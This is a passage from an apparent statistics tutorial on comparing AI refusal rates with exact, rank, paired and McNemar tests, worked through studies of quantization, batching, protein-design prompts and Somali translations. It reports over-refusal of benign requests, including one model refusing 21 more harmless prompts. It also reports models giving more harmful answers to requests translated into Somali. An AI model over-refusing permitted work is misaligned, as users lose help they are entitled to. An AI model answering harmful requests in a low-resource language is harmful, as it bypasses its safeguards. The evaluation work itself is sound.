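When a model refuses none of n prompts, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n for the true refusal rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of no refusals in n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Zero refusals in 200 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so a developer who reports "no over-refusals" on that many prompts has not ruled out refusing one harmless request in 70. (The limits in the table are a little higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

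The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one group's rate is higher than the other's. For 0 of 200 against 5 of 200, the probability that the model's true refusal rate is higher on security prompts is 98.5%. This figure depends on the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's (1969) result that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with a far more pessimistic assumption, in which each group's rate starts at the extreme least favourable to the difference. Under that assumption, the probability falls to 97.0%, which is one minus half of Fisher's p-value.

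### Rank tests and skewed outcomes

Researchers who distrust the t-test often switch to a rank test, such as the *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test* for two separate groups. It sorts all the outcomes together, replaces each with its position in the order, and compares the positions between the groups. Switching doesn't help with yes-or-no data, because all refusals tie with each other and so do all answers. For the medical and security prompts, the rank test gives p = 0.0085 and chi-square gives p = 0.0084.

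The choice between the t-test and the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test matters once an outcome can take more than two values. An evaluator might sample ten replies to each prompt and record the share refused, which is typically 0 or 1 for most prompts and in between for the rest. Suppose the model always refuses 18 of 200 medical prompts and never refuses the others. Out of 200 security prompts, it refuses 90 two times out of ten and never refuses the other 110. Both means are 9%, so the t-test finds no difference (p = 1), but the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about one in a trillion.

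Both results are correct. The rank test tests whether a random prompt from one group is as likely to score above a random prompt from the other as below it. Here the security prompt scores higher in 41% of such pairings and the medical prompt in 9%. That difference may interest someone who studies how consistent a model is. But a refusal rate measures how likely a user who sends one question is to be refused, and that likelihood is no higher for security questions than for medical ones.

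*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012) shows that the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney rank test can pick up a small difference in shape. Fagerland simulated two skewed groups of 1,000 with equal means and equal medians, but standard deviations that differed by 10%. Welch's t-test was significant in about 5% of runs, as it should be when the means are equal. The rank test was significant in 99% of runs for one family of distributions and 28% for another. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rank test can also pick up differences in shape without skewness. When two symmetric distributions had the same centre but very different spreads, the test was significant about 17% of the time. A corrected version that estimates its variance from the data came close to 5%.

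Urbano studied the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, a rank test for paired scores. It takes the difference between the two scores for each item, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. He measured skewness in 53,703 pairs of search systems so that his simulations would use realistic levels. He then simulated 100,000 samples for each condition, with a true mean difference of zero, and counted how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% threshold.

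| Skewness of the differences | t-test, 50 items | t-test, 500 items | Signed-rank, 50 items | Signed-rank, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 31.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 5.8% | 49.3% | 100% |

When skewness is extreme, the t-test is imperfect at 50 items but becomes accurate with more data, while the signed-rank test gets worse. Its calculation assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero, and a larger sample makes it easier to detect that they aren't. Urbano found that both tests' false-positive rates stayed near 5% from 50 items upwards when the differences were symmetric but had heavy tails or came in coarse steps.

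The signed-rank test can falsely show a change in the mean when it compares refusal frequencies, but not when it compares a single yes-or-no reply from each of two model versions. With single replies, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so a mean of zero implies symmetry, and the test reduces to a form of McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no data. With frequencies, an update could lower the chance of refusal by 10 percentage points on nine prompts in ten and raise it by 90 points on the tenth, leaving the mean unchanged. If the evaluator knew these chances exactly for 50 random prompts, the signed-rank test would show a significant fall in about 97.5% of samples. The t-test would show a significant change in about 12%, which is also too many, but with 400 prompts its error rate would drop to about 5%.

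In *Against normality testing*, Frumento (2023) nonetheless recommends rank tests as the default, except in tiny samples or when the data are fairly symmetric, with short tails and no outliers. In his simulations of two groups of 25, the rank test and the t-test had power of 0.90 and 0.43, respectively, when the data contained a cluster of outliers. On normal data, their power was nearly equal (0.39 and 0.41). The rank test's Type I error rate stayed at or below about 5%.

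The studies disagree mainly because they define "no difference" differently. Frumento drew both groups from the same distribution under the null hypothesis and shifted one group's entire distribution by a constant under the alternative. Fagerland and Urbano kept the means equal (Fagerland also kept the medians equal) but let the shapes differ. Refusal frequencies fit the second approach better. Scores piled up at 0 and 1 can't all shift by five points without some passing those limits, so any change in the mean also changes the shape. Frumento refers readers to Fay and Proschan (2010) on the different null hypotheses of these tests, and recommends a t-test for anyone who wants to compare means.

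### Ratings and severity levels

Some evaluations grade replies on a scale, such as helpfulness from 1 to 7, instead of labelling them. Urbano's simulations suggest that having so few possible scores has little effect on the t-test's reliability. A more serious problem is that a mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which the rater's instructions may not justify. Such a scale is *ordinal*, meaning that its scores have a meaningful order but the distances between them may not be meaningful. Fagerland otherwise argues for the t-test in large studies, but considers rank tests most useful for ordinal data.

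When outcomes are severity levels, the t-test's result can depend on the numbers assigned to each level. Suppose a judge grades 200 replies from each of two models as harmless, minor or serious. Model A gives 190 harmless replies and 10 serious ones, while Model B gives 180 harmless and 20 minor.

| Analysis | Model A | Model B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, with levels numbered 0, 1, 2 (Welch) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
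| Mean score, with levels numbered 0, 1, 10 (Welch) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Chance of the worse reply in a random pairing (Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney) | 5% | 9.5% | 0.09 |
| Share of serious replies (Fisher) | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |

The rank test avoids the arbitrary numbers, but it also tends to rate B as worse, because B's replies are imperfect more often. It can't account for how much worse a serious reply is than a minor one. If the evaluator cares about serious replies, the clearest approach is to fix a cut-off in advance and compare the share of each model's replies above it, which makes the outcome yes-or-no again. However, this discards the difference between harmless and minor replies.

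### Shuffling and resampling

A *permutation test* does not use a bell curve. The evaluator shuffles the topic labels among the 400 outcomes thousands of times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. For two equal groups with yes-or-no outcomes, this test is equivalent to Fisher's exact test, so it gives the same p-values and is just as conservative.

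The *bootstrap* imitates drawing new test sets. The evaluator draws 200 outcomes from each group's data, putting each one back before drawing the next, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. The middle 95% of the resampled gaps forms an interval. The method works for almost any statistic, but it can't produce an outcome that the sample lacks. If a group has 0 refusals in 200 responses, every resample also has 0, so the interval for its refusal rate again runs from 0% to 0%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often, much like the usual ones.

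A more refined bootstrap resamples the t statistic itself. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) recounts a proof that this improves on the normal approximation for skewed data without very heavy tails, but the proof excludes outcomes that fall on evenly spaced values, such as ones and zeros. Müller also warns that in studies of rare events, or of a few clusters of unequal size, the effective sample can be much smaller than the number of observations, which makes the t-test less reliable.

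| Method | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Whether the two means are equal |
| Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney | Whether a random outcome from one group is as likely to be higher as lower than one from the other |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Whether paired differences are symmetric around zero |
| Permutation test | Whether the two groups have the same distribution, so that labels are interchangeable |
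| Bootstrap | How much a chosen statistic would vary between samples |

For yes-or-no outcomes in separate groups, the first, second and fourth rows describe the same hypothesis, because the rate determines the whole distribution. For graded outcomes they describe different hypotheses, so a permutation test of the difference in means can go wrong, as Student's test does, when the groups differ in both size and spread.

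### Why not test for normality first?

A normality test, such as the Shapiro-Wilk test, is a poor way to decide whether to use the t-test, though the practice is common. It is pointless for refusal labels, since ones and zeros are never normally distributed. For graded outcomes, the result depends too much on sample size. In Frumento's simulated example, a visibly lopsided sample of 25 observations passes (p = 0.116) and a symmetric, bell-shaped sample of 1,000 fails (p = 0.002), although the t-test would be far safer for the larger sample. He also ran the Shapiro-Wilk test on 292 variables from data sets supplied with the statistical program R. It rejected normality for 24% of the variables with at most 30 observations, 72% of those with more than 50, and all 14 of those with more than 250.

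The recipe then applies a rank test to data that fail the normality check. In a large evaluation with skewed scores, this would replace a t-test that still works with a test of a different hypothesis. The evaluator might then report a change in refusal rates when only the shape of the score distribution had changed.

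## What changes when two model versions answer the same prompts?

In the running example, the old version refused 70 of the 400 prompts and the new version refused 54. Both versions answered the same prompts, and tests that use this fact give a p-value of about 0.02. Treating the results as if they came from two separate groups of prompts gives z = 0.04/0.0256 = 1.57 and a p-value of 0.12, which would suggest that the drop of four percentage points could easily be chance.

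### Why shared prompts shrink the standard error

Let A be the old version's label on a prompt (1 or 0) and B the new version's. The evaluator needs the variance of the difference A − B. Subtracting each version's mean μ and squaring gives

[(A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B)]² = (A − μ_A)² + (B − μ_B)² − 2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B).

Averaged over all prompts, the first two terms on the right are the variances of A and B. The last is twice their *covariance*, which is positive when the two versions tend to refuse the same prompts. So

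Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

In an unpaired comparison, the prompts are drawn independently, so the covariance is zero and the two variances add. When both versions answer the same prompts, Miller subtracts the covariance term from this sum and divides by n, the number of prompts, to get the variance of the mean difference.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is the share of prompts that both versions refuse, minus the product of the two refusal rates. If the versions refused independently of each other, we would expect both to refuse about 9 of the 400 prompts (400 × 0.175 × 0.135). They both refused 40. This gives

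Cov(A, B) = 40/400 − 0.175 × 0.135 = 0.0764,

Var(A − B) = 0.1444 + 0.1168 − 2 × 0.0764 = 0.1084.

Without the covariance term, the variance would be 0.2612, more than twice as large.

The *paired t-test* checks whether the mean of the 400 per-prompt differences is zero. Of these differences, 30 are +1 (only the old version refused), 14 are −1 (only the new one refused) and 356 are 0. Their mean is 0.04 and the standard error is √(0.1084/399) = 0.0165, so t = 2.43 with 399 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.016. The 95% interval for the fall in refusal rate is 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, compared with −1.0 to 9.0 for the unpaired test. Matching the paired test's precision with separate prompts for each version would take about 960 prompts per version.

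Miller attributes the covariance to the prompts. He splits each score into the average score the model would get on that prompt and a random remainder from sampling one reply. The remainders of two models are unrelated, so only the averages can covary. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that both versions tend to refuse the same prompts.

When the two variances are similar, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share roughly equal to the correlation between the outcomes. In the running example, the correlation is 0.59 and the variance falls by 58%. (Miller's own illustration understates the gain. For two equally variable scores with a correlation of 0.5, he has the variance falling by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives a fall of a half, to 1/12.)

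The paired standard error could also be larger than the unpaired one, if one version tended to answer the prompts that the other refused. That would be unusual for two versions of one model, but the paired standard error would still be the correct one to report.

### McNemar's test

The gap of 16 refusals comes entirely from the 44 discordant pairs, the prompts that one version refused and the other answered. The other 356 prompts don't affect the gap because each adds the same amount to both versions' refusal totals, one if both refused and zero if both answered.

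Quinn McNemar built a test on this in 1947. If the two true refusal rates are equal, a discordant pair is as likely to be a refusal by the old version alone as by the new version alone. The 44 discordant pairs then behave like 44 tosses of a fair coin. We would expect 22 of each kind, with a standard deviation of √44/2 = 3.32. The old version alone refused 30, which is 8 more than expected, or 2.41 standard deviations. With b for the pairs that only the old version refuses and c for those that only the new one refuses, the squared distance is

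χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 16²/44 = 5.82.

With one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.016.

The concordant pairs still affect the size of the change. Suppose the evaluator added 3,600 bland prompts that both versions answered. McNemar's χ² would stay at 5.82 and the p-value at 0.016, but the refusal rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points instead of 4.

McNemar's test and the paired t-test agree almost exactly because they use nearly the same variance. McNemar's test takes the variance of a difference to be (b + c)/n, which is correct if the true rates are equal. The t-test also subtracts the square of the observed mean difference. It follows that

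t² = (n − 1)χ² / (n − χ²),

which here gives 5.89, or t = 2.43. Student's t and Pearson's chi-square have almost the same relationship in the unpaired case.

Pearson's chi-square on the paired table (40, 30, 14 and 316) tests whether the two versions tend to refuse the same prompts, not whether their refusal rates differ. The result, χ² = 138 with a tiny p-value, confirms the expected overlap, and χ² would be very large even if the two refusal rates were identical. Using this test to compare the rates is an easy mistake because the paired table has the same shape as an unpaired one.

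### Exact, mid-p or one-sided?

The chi-square form approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve, while the exact form adds them up directly. The chance of 30 or more heads in 44 fair tosses is 0.0113, which doubles to p = 0.023 to allow for a change in either direction. The *mid-p* form counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. That split has a probability of 0.0065, so the two-sided p-value falls to 0.016. A fourth form subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, much like Yates's correction.

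Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how these forms behave in 9,595 scenarios with equal true rates and 10 to 100 pairs. They also calculated how many pairs each form needs for 80% power. The last three columns of the table give their results, with power calculated for a true difference of 15 points.

| Form | p for 30 against 14 | p for 5 against 0 | Mean Type I error | Highest Type I error | Pairs for 80% power |
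|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.016 | 0.025 | 4.30% | 5.37% | 103 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.024 | 0.074 | 1.90% | 3.57% | 114 |
| Exact | 0.023 | 0.063 | 2.01% | 3.67% | 113 |
| Mid-p | 0.016 | 0.031 | 3.49% | 4.95% | 104 |

Like Fisher's exact test, the exact form keeps the error rate below 5% but has less power. The mid-p form doesn't guarantee this, but its error rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. The plain chi-square form exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p for any situation, and plain chi-square for people who can accept small violations of the 5% limit. They advise against the exact and corrected forms. *TRIAGE* notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

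This advice matters most when there are few discordant pairs. With five or fewer, the exact form cannot reach p < 0.05, even if the same version refused in all of them. With 44, the exact, mid-p and plain forms all give p < 0.05 at the same splits (29 to 15 or more lopsided), so the evaluator in the running example loses no power by using the exact form. Refusal tests can have few discordant pairs even with thousands of prompts, because modern models refuse so few harmless requests.

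A one-sided test looks for a change in only one direction. For a fall in refusals, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.011, half the two-sided one. Using it is valid if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the data and would treat a rise in refusals the same as no change. Similarly, a developer who only wants to block releases that refuse more harmless prompts could use a one-sided test for a rise. Choosing the direction after seeing the data doubles the Type I error rate from 5% to 10%.

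### Detecting a drop of less than one point

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether running a model with fewer computing resources makes it less accurate. They measured correct answers rather than refusals, but the calculation is the same. They gave the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks to Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and to modified versions of it. Most of the modifications were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time.

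For each modified version of a model, one study counted the questions that only the original got right (b) and those that only the modified version got right (c). It called b/(b + c) the *degradation probability*, which is 1/2 when the two versions are equally accurate, and used the exact one-sided McNemar test to check whether it was higher.

They also ran four controls that in theory should change nothing: a plain rerun, a different software engine, one graphics processor instead of eight, and a different model of processor. The table shows three of the controls and three quantized versions.

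| Version | Only original right | Only modified right | Answers flipped | Accuracy drop (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| One processor | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Different processor model | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
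| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the controls, between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or back, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. None of the four controls showed a change in accuracy that was close to significant. The 8-bit attention cache, which stores intermediate results that the model reuses while writing, lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a clearly significant drop. However, an unpaired z-test on the same totals gives z = 1.79 and a two-sided p-value of 0.07.

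The number of flips is a poor measure of harm. The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but in one the flips were balanced, while in the other 54% were for the worse. Kübler and colleagues contrast their test with an earlier rule of thumb that treats 5% or more flips as a sign of damage, under which both versions would count as damaged. Likewise, a large number of discordant pairs for refusals shows that behaviour changed on many prompts, but not that the refusal rate rose or fell.

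Their use of the exact form seems to conflict with Fagerland and colleagues' recommendation against it. With more than 2,000 discordant pairs, the choice of form makes no practical difference. For the attention cache, the chi-square form gives a one-sided p-value of 0.000016 and the exact form gives 0.000017.

Kübler and colleagues' rule for combining the six benchmarks is easier to question. They treat a model as degraded if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%. The first test pools all the questions and gives the p-values in the table, the second uses the most significant drop on any single benchmark, and the third, Fisher's method, combines the six separate p-values. This rule could push the Type I error rate as high as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. It also affects borderline cases. A version with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points and had a pooled p-value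 of 0.21, but the other two tests both gave about 0.013, so the rule classes it as degraded.

For graded scores, they recommend a paired permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each prompt's score difference and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as large as the observed one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark they scored by overlap with reference answers, the test gave p = 0.00001 for the 4-bit version. Converting the scores to right or wrong first gave p = 0.042.

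### Should the evaluator drop prompts that never change?

Concordant pairs don't affect McNemar's test, yet they cost as much to run as any others. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. To find them, they ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and identified 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark, while keeping 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. (The paper puts the number of remaining questions at 6,807, but the subtraction gives 6,428.)

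This works for quantization because the modified model is a slightly noisy copy of the original, so the flips occur mostly on questions where the original was already close to giving a different answer. A retrained version may differ more systematically. If a developer trains a model to stop refusing questions about drug overdoses, the answers may change on exactly the prompts that the old version refused every time.

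In the running example, suppose the old version always refused 20 of the 30 prompts that only it refused, and the other 10 and the 14 newly refused prompts were all unstable. Trimming would remove those 20 prompts and leave 10 against 14, so refusals would appear to rise slightly instead of falling. Trimming is therefore risky when the update was meant to change refusals. It also makes refusal rates on the remaining prompts useless as estimates for ordinary prompts.

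### The serving settings have to match

Evaluators who use a paired test attribute the discordant pairs to the version change and chance, which is wrong if something else also changed between the two runs. They normally hold the system prompt, temperature and judge constant, but are less likely to think about the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching alone can turn a refusal into an answer. He sent the same prompts to the same models at temperature zero and varied only the batch conditions. In a first study of three small models, labels changed 0.51% of the time on safety prompts and 0.14% of the time on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found only 17 were real. Most of the rest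 were refusals in different words that the automatic scorer had misread. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, but it depends on one person's judgement.

A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than others. The rate varied from 0% to 2.39% between models and was highest in those whose wording also changed most under batching. Across the 15 models, 159 changes were from answering to refusing and 81 were from refusing to answering. In a separate study that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards the less safe answer, though there was no detectable overall effect.

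The most direct evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic can change labels is Kadadekar's experiment on 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. Under the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 labels changed again. With an option that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, no labels changed and every reply was word for word the same. The evidence is strong for the three models tested, which had one to three billion parameters and ran on one type of processor, but larger models may behave differently.

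Effects of this size could matter in a paired comparison, which depends on so few prompts. A rate of 0.16% would affect less than one of our 400 prompts, but 2.39% would affect about ten. If mismatched batches caused ten of the 30 refusals that only the old version gave, the split without them would be 20 to 14 (p = 0.30). If they caused five changes in each direction, the split without them would be 25 to 9 (p = 0.006), so the mismatch would have made the evidence of a difference look weaker than it was.

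The evaluator should run both versions on the same hardware and software, with the same batch settings, preferably those that users will get. Comparing two runs of the old version, as in the controls of Kübler and colleagues, shows how many discordant pairs appear when nothing has changed.

### What two published totals allow

Readers who have only the two refusal rates can't run McNemar's test, but they can work out the range of results it could give. If the versions refused 70 and 54 prompts, b − c must be 16, but the number of discordant pairs, b + c, depends on how many prompts both versions refused.

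| Both refuse | Only old refuses | Only new refuses | Discordant pairs | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16.0 | 0.00006 |
| 40 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 5.82 | 0.016 |
| 29 | 41 | 25 | 66 | 3.88 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 61 | 45 | 106 | 2.42 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 70 | 54 | 124 | 2.06 | 0.15 |

The same two rates can therefore occur with overwhelming evidence of a change or with hardly any. The fourth row is close to what we would expect if the versions refused independently, and its p-value matches that of the unpaired test. Two versions of a model usually agree more than that, so the unpaired p-value is normally a cautious upper limit on the paired one. The fall is significant at the 5% level if the two versions refused at least 29 of the same prompts. That seems likely for closely related versions, but we can't confirm it from the totals alone.

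In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Only overall accuracies were public, so he used an unpaired test and noted that a paired test would probably have more power. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9% and GPT-4o 89.1%, a gap of about 112 questions. The per-question results are missing, but these scores imply that exactly one model was right on at most about 2,950 questions. Even at that maximum, McNemar's test gives p = 0.04 before any correction (treating the rounded percentages as exact). The uncorrected gap is therefore significant at the 0.05 level whatever the per-question results were, but whether it remains significant depends on the correction.

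Readers can't test a developer's comparison of model versions without the rates and the number of prompts behind it. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives its comparison in words: the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Anthropic likewise described Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

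Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from 2025, gives refusal rates on benign requests of 0.08% (± 0.09%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (± 0.07%) for Opus 4. Both ranges extend below zero, which a refusal rate can't do, so a Wilson interval would be better. A paired test isn't possible from these figures because they don't include how many requests only one model refused.

Pairing the replies by prompt would hardly matter in this case. If the margins of error are at the usual 95% level, they imply about 3,800 replies per model, with about three refusals from one model and two from the other. For those counts, the exact McNemar test gives p = 1 however many of the refusals were to the same prompts.

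A larger gap can be convincing without paired data. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists over-refusal rates of 0.06% for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. On a shared set of 1,500 prompts, those rates would mean about one refusal for Mythos Preview and 11 for Opus 4.6. Even if the two models refused entirely different prompts, the exact p-value would be 0.006. However, the excerpt from the summary doesn't give the number of prompts. On 500 prompts, the same rates would mean about zero refusals and four, a difference the exact test could not distinguish from chance.

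Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing one more count. Given the number of prompts and the two refusal totals, the number of prompts that both versions refused determines all four cells of the paired table. Miller recommends publishing the difference between the models with its paired standard error, and the correlation between their scores. The correlation also lets readers calculate the paired standard error themselves:

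SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation ).

In the running example, standard errors of 1.90 and 1.71 points and a correlation of 0.59 give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference, so the four-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

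## Can comparisons between subgroups be paired as well?

An evaluator can pair a comparison between subgroups by writing *matched prompts*, which are versions of one request that differ only in the feature under study, such as the language, the group named or the stated user. Each prompt then has a counterpart in the other subgroup, so McNemar's test applies as it did to two model versions.

The medical and security prompts in the running example are not paired. The new version refused 9% of the medical prompts and 18% of the security prompts. The topic could explain the gap, or security prompts might contain alarming words more often. Suppose the evaluator instead writes 200 requests, each in a medical form and a security form. One pair asks for the early signs of an attack on the immune system and the early signs of an attack on a web server. Both prompts contain the word "attack" and have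 the same structure, so neither can explain a difference in refusals.

Suppose the totals are the same as before, 18 medical and 36 security refusals, and the model refuses both forms of 12 requests. It therefore refuses 6 requests only in their medical form and 24 only in their security form. McNemar's χ² is 18²/30 = 10.8 and the p-value is 0.001, compared with 0.0084 for the unpaired test. If the two refusals were unrelated, we would expect the model to refuse both forms of about three requests. With three, the p-value would be 0.009.

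Good matches remove differences in topic and wording regardless of how the model responds, but they reduce the standard error only if the model tends to refuse both versions of the same requests.

### Cochran's Q for three or more versions

*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to k matched versions of each request. With G for the number of refusals of each version and L for the number of refusals of each request,

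Q = (k − 1) × [ k ΣG² − (ΣG)² ] / ( k ΣL − ΣL² ).

The evaluator compares Q to the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A request that every version refuses, or that none refuses, adds nothing to the denominator. With two versions, Q equals McNemar's χ².

Suppose the evaluator adds a financial form of each request and the model refuses 24 of those. It refuses all three forms of 10 requests, two forms of 8 and one form of 32. The total is 78 refusals, and ΣL² is 10 × 9 + 8 × 4 + 32 = 154, so

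Q = 2 × [ 3 × (18² + 36² + 24²) − 78² ] / (3 × 78 − 154) = 1008/80 = 12.6,

which gives a p-value of 0.002. Pearson's chi-square treats the three forms as separate groups and gives 7.4, with a p-value of 0.024. A significant Q shows only that the rates are not all equal, so evaluators usually follow it with McNemar's test on each pair of versions.

Weidener and colleagues used Q to compare Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on their 141 protein-design prompts. When each model's five replies to a prompt are reduced to their majority label, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agree on every prompt. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and answered none that the earlier models had refused. These counts give Q = 46, with a p-value of about one in ten billion. The published Q is 212 because they ran the test on 703 matched sets of individual replies. That treats up to five replies to the same prompt as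 separate evidence. It also matches replies by order of collection, although one model's third reply has no special link to another's third reply. The conclusion holds here, but the same practice could make a weak result look strong.

### One task at three levels of risk

The prompts in *RefusalBench* form 47 bundles. Each bundle sets the same kind of protein-design task for three targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen (borderline), and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin (dual-use). Across 18 of the 19 models, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% for benign prompts to 33.6% for borderline prompts and 41.8% for dual-use prompts.

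Weidener and colleagues compared the tiers with a Mann-Whitney test on more than 4,000 replies per tier, and report p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸⁴ for dual-use against benign. The test does not account for the bundles, and it counts the roughly 90 replies to each prompt (18 models, five replies each) as if they came from 90 different prompts. They also calculated intervals for the gap between benign and dual-use rates as if the two tiers came from separate bundles, although every bundle contains both.

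The paired test is simple for a single model. Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt and 76.6% of the benign ones, equivalent to 36 of 47. It must therefore have refused only the dual-use prompt in every discordant pair, so the split is 11 to 0 and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.001. Fisher's unpaired test gives p = 0.0005. Pairing adds no precision here because the dual-use outcome never varies and so can't covary with the benign one.

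The matches are also looser than the design suggests. In the bundle printed in the paper, the benign and dual-use prompts use different verbs, ask for different binding strengths and name different software. The dual-use prompt also labels its target a "select agent", the US term for regulated pathogens and toxins, so models may react to the label as well as to the protein. The effects of random differences in wording should mostly average out over 47 bundles, but the effect of a label that usually accompanies one tier would not. Weidener and colleagues checked that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier, but some words could still be much more common in one tier than in the others.

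### English requests and their Somali translations

*SomaliBench Eval* compares languages by pairing each of 100 harmful English requests with a native speaker's Somali translation. Four small open models responded to all 200 prompts at temperature zero.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Only English refused | Only Somali refused | Gap in points (95% interval) | Exact McNemar p |
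|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 93 | 0 | 93 (88 to 98) | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 82 | 4 | 78 (68 to 87) | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 73 | 2 | 71 (61 to 80) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 (31 to 50) | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The intervals come from a *paired bootstrap*, which resamples whole requests, so that a request's English and Somali outcomes always stay together.

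Matching kept the topics the same in both languages, but it did not improve precision for any of the four models. Llama and Gemma refused every English prompt, so their English outcomes had no variation. Aya refused five requests in Somali but answered four of them when they were asked in English. This makes the covariance between its English and Somali outcomes negative, so its paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one (5.0 points against 4.3).

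The p-values leave no doubt that the models refused less often in Somali, but answering harmful requests was only part of the reason. Many Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, and the judge labelled them "unclear". Testing harmful answers instead of refusals gives very different results. (The paper's counts are enough for these McNemar tests. For Aya they give only an upper limit, because the overlap between its answers in the two languages is unknown.)

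| Model | Harmful requests answered in English | Answered in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Exact p for the change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 12 | 81 | 0.0005 |
| Aya 23 8B | 17 | 4 | 91 | at most 0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 71 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.002 |

Llama and Gemma gave more harmful answers in Somali, Qwen gave the same number, and Aya gave fewer. The refusal gaps are therefore a misleading measure of danger for two of the four models.

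A translation also changes more than the language. The author tried 50 harmless Somali prompts and judged 32% of Gemma's replies helpful, compared with at most 2% for any other model, which suggests that the other models could barely write useful Somali. The English prompts come from two public safety benchmarks that may be in the models' training data, whereas the translations almost certainly aren't. The system prompt, which told the models to be harmless, was in English throughout. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences, and pairing can't separate them.

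### Swapping the group named in the request

Replacing a group's name in a prompt changes less of the text than translating the whole prompt. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups, such as Mexicans, Muslims and transgender women, into 800 templates for harmful requests about a group of people. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (at two safety settings) and sorted the replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal.

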